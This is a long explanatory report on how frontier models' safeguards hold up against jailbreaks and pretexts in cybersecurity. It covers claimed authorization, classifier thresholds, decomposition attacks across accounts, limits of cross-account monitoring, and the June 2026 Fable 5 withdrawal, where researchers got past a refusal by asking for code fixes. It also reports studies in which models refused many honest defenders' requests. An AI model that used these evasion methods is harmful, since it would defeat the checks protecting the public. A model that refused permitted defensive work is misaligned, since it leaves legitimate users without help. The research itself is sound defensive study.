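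FAR.AI and AISI also draw different lessons from the unevenness they both found. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's security depends on the leading model with the weakest safeguards. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models still help by delaying when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Which of them is right depends on the task. If Grok 4.5 can do what the attacker wants, Fable 5's safeguards won't stop him. If only the best model can do it, he has to jailbreak that model, and how well it works afterward also matters.

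### How much ability a model loses when jailbroken

Early jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse. A model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role has less capacity left for the question, and researchers call the resulting drop in quality a "jailbreak tax". This could reassure developers somewhat, since a jailbreak that produces bad advice on pathogens is less dangerous.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether jailbreaks still make models less capable. They took 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, British and American government testers, and academic papers. They used these on five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined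 attacker would.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking. Much of the difference came from ciphers, which the stronger models could read and Haiku often couldn't. Every model stronger than Haiku lost less than 10% to jailbreaks that used role-play or planted instructions.

The loss of accuracy matters only if the jailbreak also gets past the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifier system. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. A few complex ciphers usually did, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Only one jailbreak, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, did well on both measures, evading the classifier 92 to 100% of the time and reducing Opus 4.6's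 accuracy by about 2%.

So the tax still falls on attackers who rely on elaborate disguises, but hardly on those with the means to run the best automated attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is also an adaptive attack, a kind that FAR.AI excluded from its standard, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on Fable 5, which came out later.

Multiple-choice questions are a mild test of how much jailbreaks degrade a model's performance. Accuracy fell further on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment with an agent task the average loss was 40%, even on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. But an average over many jailbreaks is a poor guide to the loss from the one an attacker would choose. Hacking also takes many steps, yet OpenAI's best automated jailbreak barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hacking benchmark when the safeguards weren't blocking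 anything, from 83.6% to 83.0%. AISI likewise saw little loss on public hacking benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. The advice is more credible because a reliable tax would have made it easier for Anthropic to make that argument.

The more text a jailbreak added to a question, the more accuracy the model tended to lose (the rank correlation was 0.69). A pretext as short as "I own this server" should therefore leave the model nearly all of its ability, though none of the 28 jailbreaks tested was a plain claim of that kind, as far as the published descriptions show.

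### What happens when a user claims authorization

An experimenter could measure the effect of a pretext by sending the same request with and without a claim of authorization and comparing the answers. FAR.AI's test doesn't allow this comparison because Timm and colleagues don't report the effect of false authority separately from the other 66 techniques they used. They also chose technical requests that a user couldn't easily make look innocent, which excludes the cases where a cover story should help most. For example, a request to find a way into a company's login server would probably have been too ambiguous to include.

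*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such an experiment, though its users were honest. The researchers, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, collected 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams have permission to defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

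The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or deflecting answers as refusals. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without them. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent tasks, including 43.8% for requests for help securing a system against attack.

Saying that the work was authorized didn't help. Students who mentioned their team, the competition or their permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Students may have explained themselves only when a request sounded dangerous, which could account for the difference, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from the prompts and sent them again. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

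They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, or that the claim drew attention to how sensitive the request was. Either explanation would be awkward for developers, because an honest tester who explains her purpose would do worse than one who doesn't.

This result is based on a small sample. The published percentages imply that only about 135 of the 2,390 conversations contained a claim, so the rewriting avoided roughly 11 refusals. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate when a claim accompanied attack vocabulary, seems to be based on about ten conversations. The researchers also describe rewriting prompts that the models had refused. A model may answer an unchanged prompt on the second attempt, so part of the drop in refusals might have occurred without rewriting. Resending the original prompts would have shown how much.

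Attackers rely heavily on claims of authorization, and Cisco Talos found that these usually worked, which seems to conflict with the evidence that such claims make refusals more likely. One reason may be that successes are overrepresented in leftover logs. Another is that the models answered 88% of the students' requests without any claim, so adding one could do little to raise that rate but could lower it considerably by arousing suspicion. Attackers often make the claim after a refusal, when they have nothing to lose, as did the hacker who told Gemini that he was in a capture-the-flag contest. A claim could raise the refusal rate for harmless-looking requests and lower it for suspicious ones, and an average over the students' questions would show only the increase.

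The models' age is also a problem, because developers have since added classifiers and some have changed how they treat security work. The claim should make no difference on Fable 5, whose classifiers are supposed to block penetration testing regardless. OpenAI allows more dual-use work on GPT-5.6 Sol and reserves the riskier kinds for verified users, so a false story may have more effect there.

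Other evidence is mostly anecdotal. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) prints two requests for identical actions, one that a model refused and one that it carried out. The pair illustrates how much presentation can matter, but it doesn't show how often a reframed request succeeds. FAR.AI's earlier test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a success rate for a false identity, but it used an elaborate prompt on a weakly guarded model.

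The most common pretext in attackers' own logs is thus among the least measured. Testers have spent thousands of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chip-hours on jailbreaks that few criminals could devise, but hardly anyone has counted how often a claim such as "this is for a bug bounty" changes a current model's answer. An inexpensive experiment could measure this. Testers would send a few hundred security requests, from routine to plainly suspicious, to the full service with its classifiers on. They would send each request many times with no claim, with a bare claim and with a detailed one. They should also record what happens when the user makes the claim only after a refusal, because several of the attackers got past the safeguards that way.

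## Why a false claim of legitimacy is hard to refuse

Suppose an honest tester and an intruder send a model identical requests about a login server, each claiming that the client has hired them. If the model has only the text, it can help both, refuse both or answer at random, but it can't favour the tester. Better training doesn't change this, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes the two.

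False pretexts usually have flaws. The attacker in Mexico claimed to be doing bug bounty work but undermined that story by adding rules about deleting logs. When a model complies despite a clue like that, it is an engineering failure that developers can make rarer. Most of the reasons pretexts work are partly limits in principle and partly engineering problems, and more work on the model helps only with the engineering problems.

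### What separates a defender's request from an attacker's

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes, mainly by weighing how much each kind of help would benefit attackers against how much it would benefit defenders.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, tampering with logs | Block |
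| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, bug bounties, writing exploits, guessing passwords | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

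The prohibited class includes requests for help with some things that defenders do regularly, such as getting past antivirus software to test it. Anthropic blocks these requests because they help attackers far more than defenders. A false pretext shouldn't work here, since even a true explanation wouldn't. Benign requests don't need a pretext. Lying is most useful for high-risk dual-use requests, where many people have an honest reason to ask and the harm could be serious.

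Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. Anthropic treats searching for a software flaw as high risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find that flaw. But when a user submits code for checking, nobody knows yet what flaws it contains or how hard they are to find, so the classifier can only estimate the risk. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Developers can still specify more precisely than they used to which requests a model should refuse. Anthropic counts the study of malware as benign, but the 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 34.3% of the students' requests for help with it.

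One way to take the reward out of lying is to ignore what users say about their purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, written mostly at the AI security company Irregular, proposes that developers rate five properties of a request:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
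- how much the answer could help defenders
- how often honest users ask for such things

Checking private code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw is the main technical work of an attack. A model that also finds live targets and runs the exploits on them carries out nearly the whole attack. The user's stated reason doesn't change how much each task contributes.

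This approach disadvantages honest testers, because it ignores their true explanations along with the false ones. It also leaves room for some lies. The word "private" in the example is an unverified claim, and the code may belong to a company that the user has just broken into.

A policy that ignores stated purpose altogether would also discard some useful evidence. One of the framework's two requests for identical actions adds an opening described as explicitly malicious. A model has good reason to refuse someone who announces a crime, because honest people rarely do that. A claim of permission is less informative, since both honest people and criminals make it.

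### What an unverified claim is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a claim should change a model's estimate of the risk:

odds after the claim = odds before × (share of malicious users who make it ÷ share of honest users who make it)

Here the odds are the number of malicious users for each honest one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the people who send a certain security request are malicious, so the odds are 1 to 99. If malicious users are as likely as honest users to say "this is for a bug bounty", the fraction in brackets equals one and the claim leaves the risk at 1%.

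Now suppose that 90% of honest users hold some credential and only 5% of malicious users do. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them malicious, 8,910 honest users and five malicious ones hold it. The risk that a holder is malicious is 5 in 8,915, or about 0.06%. The credential is useful, even though a few malicious users have it, because it is harder for them to get than for honest users. Access programmes for verified users try to create this difference.

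A user who lacks the credential is also more likely to be malicious. In this example, 990 honest users and 95 malicious ones lack it, so the risk rises to nearly 9%. A developer that refused all of them would turn away about ten honest people for every malicious one.

A claim can even count against the person making it. If malicious users made the bug bounty claim three times as often as honest ones, the claim would raise the chance that a user is malicious from 1% to about 3%. A model that learned this pattern might become more suspicious of people who state their authorization, as the models in Campbell and colleagues' study seemed to do. Even so, about 97 of every 100 people making the claim would be honest.

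A claim also becomes weaker evidence of honesty once models start to act on it. If a developer trained its model to trust the words "bug bounty", attackers would soon learn to use them.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes how a model can mistake a conversation for verification. A user claims to be the model's developer, and the model replies that it can't confirm this. The user then asks for a test. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, grades the replies and declares the user verified. The test uses no evidence from outside the conversation, so an impostor can pass it.

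The consequences in that case were limited. After accepting the story, the model wrote that it could see details of its hidden settings, but it still refused requests for passwords, access keys and internal network addresses. A false identity does less damage if the model's rules on dangerous requests don't depend on who the user claims to be.

Ordinary software avoids this problem by checking a login or a cryptographic credential, which a user can't create just by typing a sentence. Engineering can't turn a typed claim into proof, but developers can connect a model to such checks if someone issues the credentials and decides who deserves them.

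### Where to set the threshold

A classifier estimates how harmful a request looks, and the developer sets the threshold at which it blocks the request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more honest ones. Anthropic made its safety margin, the probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Another invented example shows the cost. Of 1,000,000 requests, 10,000 are harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings.

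| | Catches 95% of harmful requests, wrongly blocks 5% of honest ones | Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through | 500 | 100 |
| Honest requests blocked | 49,500 | 148,500 |
| Honest share of all blocked requests | 84% | 94% |

The stricter setting stops 400 more harmful requests and blocks 99,000 more honest ones, about 248 for each extra harmful request it stops. Honest requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so most blocked requests are honest at either setting. A complaint from a blocked honest user therefore doesn't show that the classifier is badly made.

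Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the harmful requests could lead to. Few people would accept 248 blocked users to prevent one spam campaign, but they might accept far more to prevent a biological attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was once enough to send the user to a weaker model, although Fable 5 later answered it normally.

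The safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak makes a request look slightly less harmful than it is. This may get a request within the margin past the classifier, but that request was probably harmless anyway. To get something clearly dangerous, the attacker must lower the classifier's estimate of harm by much more.

The margin helps less against a good pretext, because the dishonest request looks the same as an honest one. A margin wide enough to block dishonest requests also blocks the honest ones. Anthropic has accepted blocking both for penetration testing on Fable 5.

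The trade-off between refusing legitimate requests and answering harmful ones is unavoidable when the two requests are identical. When they differ, a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, and Anthropic's classifiers have improved. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which it judged requests without affecting the answers.

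The later system saves computation by checking traffic in two stages. A lightweight check examines all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a more thorough classifier, so the whole system adds only 3.5% to the computation required. In testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A jailbreak that got answers to only seven would not have counted, so this result isn't evidence that nothing harmful got through.

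The refusal rates come from different samples, and neither measures how many of the refused requests were harmful. Still, the improvement is large enough to suggest that many earlier false alarms were avoidable. False alarms remain a problem for security work, however. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June 2026 to block one reported jailbreak, the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

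### What proofs about filters rule out

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A filter therefore can't sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones without error.

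The researchers acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They cite decades of trouble detecting computer viruses as evidence that the practical problem is hard too. But a filter can avoid having to classify every possible program by blocking any it can't analyse, though this causes more false alarms.

Their second proof covers answers of limited length. Suppose the user has a secret code that turns any text into another, and the model can apply it. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a harmful answer in code. If a filter checks only the answer and must block anything the user could decode into something harmful, it has to block either everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues add that even two permitted answers would be enough in the worst case, since a user could treat them as a one and a zero and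 extract a forbidden text one bit at a time.

This proof holds only if the model follows the coding instructions and the filter sees only the output. A filter that also reads the request may detect that the user asked for a coded answer. OpenAI now uses filters that read a model's internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues didn't consider this kind of filter, though they doubted that anyone could guarantee its reliability.

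*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that someone could build language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish prompts designed to cause harm from innocent ones. It also finds computational limits on filtering answers, and concludes that a developer can't make a model safe by leaving all the judgement to separate filters. The proof doesn't show that any company's current model is one for which filtering prompts must fail.

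These results rule out a guarantee that filters will catch everything, but filters could still make successful attacks rare and difficult. Anthropic claims only this for its own filters, and writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

The proofs concern attackers who hide a harmful meaning from the filter. A pretext requires none of this mathematics, because a person who falsely claims to own a server can make the whole request in plain words.

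### Why another attempt helps the attacker

A pretext that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the developer bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 18%.

With ten of the $4 black-market keys that Trim recommended, an attacker would get all 100 attempts back for $40.

(These figures, too, are invented, apart from the price of the key. In practice, attackers change the wording or the story, and some of the changed versions fail for the same reason as the original, so 100 attempts may be worth far fewer independent ones.)

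Attackers can also learn from their failures. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Those who always presented their requests in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2%. Those who used Thompson sampling, a standard method that gradually favours whatever has worked while still testing alternatives, succeeded 99.4% of the time without knowing how the safeguard worked.

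The developer learns much less from the same exchange. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer still doesn't know whether the user was malicious. An honest tester may also rephrase the question and try again, so persistence alone isn't proof of bad intent.

A developer could make retries useless by always refusing a necessary step, but that would also deny the step to honest users. Otherwise, it has to make retrying burdensome or link the attempts. Linking attempts within one account is an engineering task, but linking them across accounts opened under different names is harder because it depends on knowing who the user is.

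### How harmless pieces make a harmful whole

Someone who doesn't want to lie about a whole project can split it up. Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging outputs one at a time can't prevent this. They describe a harmful text w as a set of pieces combined by a structure S:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Each piece of a harmful program may be harmless by itself. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, but backup software also encrypts files. A user can request the pieces in separate conversations and join them on his own computer. A filter that checks each answer separately can't detect how the pieces fit together, though each of its decisions may be correct.

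Blocking every piece that could form part of something harmful would make the model useless, since any text can be broken down into harmless parts, and eventually into letters. The developer could instead allow only a fixed list of requests and answers and check every combination in advance, but Glukhov and colleagues note that the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

Their argument assumes that the attacker knows the structure and which pieces to ask for, and that the pieces are worth having. If the pieces are too basic, anyone who can arrange them into working malware didn't need the model. Splitting a project is therefore most useful to someone who has a plan but lacks the skill or time to carry out the parts, as in the campaign by GTG-1002. A beginner gains less, unless he can also get the plan from the model.

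Sun and colleagues tested this approach on 491 small programming tasks with unauthorized aims. Two commercial models refused all of them when asked directly. A freely available model without refusals then split each task into requests for a better-protected service and tried to assemble the answers. With only one attempt per request, the assembled program passed its tests in 262 cases, or 53%. In the rest, splitting got past the refusals, but the pieces didn't work or didn't fit together.

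Irregular's framework has the same weakness, because it also rates one request at a time. Irregular acknowledges this and recommends additional controls that cover multiple requests. A classifier can't fix the problem by judging individual requests more accurately, because each piece is something that honest people need.

### What monitoring across requests changes

A monitor that tracks all of one person's requests can allow the first few and block the one that would complete a harmful project. This works better than judging each request separately, and it gives attackers a reason to use several accounts.

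*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that standard monitors perform poorly when an attacker spreads the evidence over many accounts. It proposes a monitor that searches other accounts for sessions related to each new request and judges them together. Requests from ten accounts for different parts of the same tool would look more suspicious together than any would alone.

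Sun and colleagues point out that the service receives exactly the same ten requests whether one attacker later combines the answers or ten honest programmers use them separately. The difference lies in what happens on the users' own computers, so no monitor, however intelligent, can detect it from the requests and account records alone.

Sun and colleagues calculated what this costs. They imagined an ideal monitor that knows exactly which function each request would supply but can't distinguish an attacker's request from an honest one for the same function. The attacker gets one attempt at each piece. The lowest attack success rate that the monitor can guarantee across all tasks is

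attack success = 1 − B/D

where B is the number of honest requests the monitor expects to block. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task, assuming it picks the necessary piece of each task that the fewest honest people ask for. To stop half of the attacks, the monitor must therefore block half of D.

Stopping every attack across the 91 tasks would have required refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 honest requests for the same functions, or 17.54%. If honest users had stable accounts that the monitor could recognize, and attackers always came from new ones, the same protection would have required refusing only about 0.80% of them. Allowing retries then undid much of the benefit. Attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

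The researchers also tested eight practical defences, each allowed to block at most 1% of the honest requests that resembled attacks and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Of the defences that stayed within both limits in the main test, the best let 97.64% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. A defence adapted from the monitor that compares accounts blocked nothing at the permitted setting.

Comparing accounts may still be useful. Sun and colleagues made the honest requests closely match the attacks and let their attackers use as many unconnected accounts as they wanted, whereas real attackers may reuse payment details, tools or phrasing. Public data doesn't show how often attackers combine answers from unconnected accounts, or how many honest users ask for the same pieces, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a real monitor would work.

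No monitor that has only the requests and ordinary account records can overcome this limit, but a developer can get past it by obtaining other information or by restricting what users can do with an answer. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between accounts, a cost for each new identity, and permissions limited to particular tasks. They warn that these measures make access harder for legitimate users and that attackers will try to evade them too.

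### Training a model both to help and to refuse

The limits described so far would apply even to a model with excellent judgement. Real models also make mistakes because of how developers train them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two often-cited explanations for these mistakes.

Some attacks exploit what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that these goals conflict. For instance, one of the researchers' attacks made the model begin with an enthusiastic agreement, after which a refusal was unlikely. When they replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, the harmful answers stopped.

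The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns many abilities from its initial training, but its refusal training covers a narrower range of situations. GPT-4 could read requests in a common computer encoding and sometimes answered harmful ones that it would have refused in ordinary English. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable to this attack because it couldn't read the encoding.

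Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. At least one of the attacks worked for each of 32 harmful requests that the companies' own testers had used or inspired. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it remained vulnerable to others. It also refused a harmless question placed inside one of the role-play prompts, because training against this kind of attack had taught it to recognize the prompt's format better than the harm in a request.

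These models are now very old, and the explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how the companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes of safeguard failures as insufficiently understood.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims such as "for research" as a way of exploiting competing objectives. Training to be helpful may explain why one model gave the bulk mailer the benefit of the doubt. But a pretext can also work when the model's goals don't conflict. A model whose only goal is to help authorized testers will also help an impostor it mistakes for one.

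Developers have since tried to make refusals depend more on reasoning. They commonly write a detailed policy and train models on examples derived from it, and OpenAI's slower monitor is a reasoning model. Reasoning can expose contradictions in a user's story, as it did at first in the Mexican case, but it can also lead the model to make excuses for the user. Either way, the user supplied most of the evidence the model is reasoning about.

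Results from Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models of 2024 were far from able to judge authorization. The researchers trained programs to predict which of the students' requests the models would refuse. A program that used a numerical representation of a request's meaning rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one 82.7% of the time. A program that used only attack vocabulary and claims of authorization did so 57.2% of the time, not much better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the models refused requests because they resembled harmful ones, not because of any reasoning about who was asking. The evidence is indirect, since a model that did reason about intent might also refuse requests that are similar in meaning.

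Some of the problems Wei and colleagues identified have turned out to be engineering problems. They thought combinations of simple attacks might be the hardest to defend against, but none of FAR.AI's combinations was a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Combined attacks are still a danger, since *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that attacks a model resists separately can succeed together.

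Wei and colleagues also argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter will miss content the model can interpret. This remains a concern, since Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the models they guard, and complex ciphers often got past them in the company's own tests. Sending suspicious requests to a stronger classifier is one way to narrow the gap without much extra computation. It would do little about a plain lie such as "I own this server", which even a small classifier can interpret but a larger one still can't verify from the conversation.

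## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government decided within a day that one reported jailbreak was dangerous enough to restrict a model already on sale around the world. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic, the model underlying both can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

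### From release to shutdown

The fullest account of the next few days is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios doesn't name them or say whether they had found anything themselves.

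Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain further. A written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

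The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Six days later, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that this appeared to be a significant new application of export controls to AI. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older Claude models kept working.

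On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from two of its readers, Anthropic and Katie Moussouris. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion, which she published as Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

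By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 did. In several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

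A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so its repairs also reveal where the flaws were. Fable 5 had refused to give the researchers this information when they asked for a security review, but gave it when they asked for repairs. The researchers didn't need a false identity or a claim of permission, because programmers routinely ask coding assistants to fix code.

Anthropic reports that in one case, Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw. Moussouris doesn't mention this, but she and Anthropic may be describing the same kind of script. A test for a patch often sends the program the input that used to trigger the flaw and checks that it no longer does harm. Running the same test on an unpatched copy would demonstrate the attack.

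Anthropic also tested other models on the same material. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest in its jailbreak study.

These comparisons show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but they don't show how much the technique could have revealed in code with less obvious flaws. If a program had a flaw that no other model could detect, someone might have learned about it by asking Fable 5 to fix the program. Amazon's researchers worked with flaws that they or the public already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't mention trying the technique on anything harder.

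Anthropic also does not explain how it prompted the weaker models. A model's task is much easier if the tester tells it which file to inspect than if it has to search a whole program.

### Why the government stepped in

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council and previously White House AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on X on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. In his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls and would be glad to lift them after a fix.

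The administration could base its case on Anthropic's own statements. The company had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, then sold a version of it to the public, relying on safeguards to make it safe. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. If the underlying model is as dangerous as Anthropic said, a hole in the safeguards has to be treated as serious until somebody establishes how far it goes, because officials could restore access after a few weeks but couldn't take back exploits that an attacker had already obtained.

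Amazon was also a credible source for the warning. It has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown and had little reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic had a fix within three weeks, which supports Sacks's claim that one was possible. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would not have been needed if the company had fixed the problem or paused access when officials first raised the problem.

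The controls are harder to defend. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who could have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the abilities the jailbreak supposedly unlocked and were using them for defence.

A Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware might explain both choices. According to a person familiar with the matter, the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from inside China and that officials hadn't mentioned this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for it.

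Some critics saw the controls as part of an earlier dispute. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks denied that the dispute and the controls were connected. Senator Mark Warner accepts that export controls on leading AI models may sometimes be justified, but he told CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious doubts about the administration's motives. Officials who disliked the company could still have been sincerely worried about the jailbreak, and the public record doesn't show whether hostility or worry mattered more.

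### Why Anthropic objected

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring, for which it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The company said that no leading developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

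This is a strong argument against requiring safeguards that nobody can circumvent. But Sacks described a smaller demand, to fix one known bypass, and the statement doesn't explain why Anthropic refused it. Anthropic may have had little choice. The company says officials had given it only verbal evidence, and nobody could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to comply by the deadline was to withdraw the models.

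By June 30, Anthropic was calling the result a borderline case within its safety margin. That description fits the flaws Fable 5 found, because the company treats finding flaws that other models can also find as low risk. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk group that the classifiers should block. The company's statement on the day of the shutdown had mentioned minor, previously known flaws but not exploit code.

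Anthropic's better defence of the demonstration is that every other model it tried could write the same thing. But an administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The real disagreement was that officials judged the jailbreak by what the model behind the safeguards could do, while Anthropic judged it by what the jailbreak had extracted.

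Anthropic's measure is better for deciding how much harm a jailbreak has done, because an attacker gains nothing from Fable 5 if Haiku 4.5 would have written the same code. The government's measure is safer for deciding what to do on the first day, before anyone has tested what else the jailbreak can extract. It becomes unreasonable if officials keep applying it after that testing is done.

Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it imposed the controls. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, published only after the two sides had settled.

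### The open letter

Two days after the directive, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, sent an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports over 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday, June 14, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* gives 54. By June 16, SC Media was reporting more than 100. These figures are consistent if people kept signing after the letter appeared.

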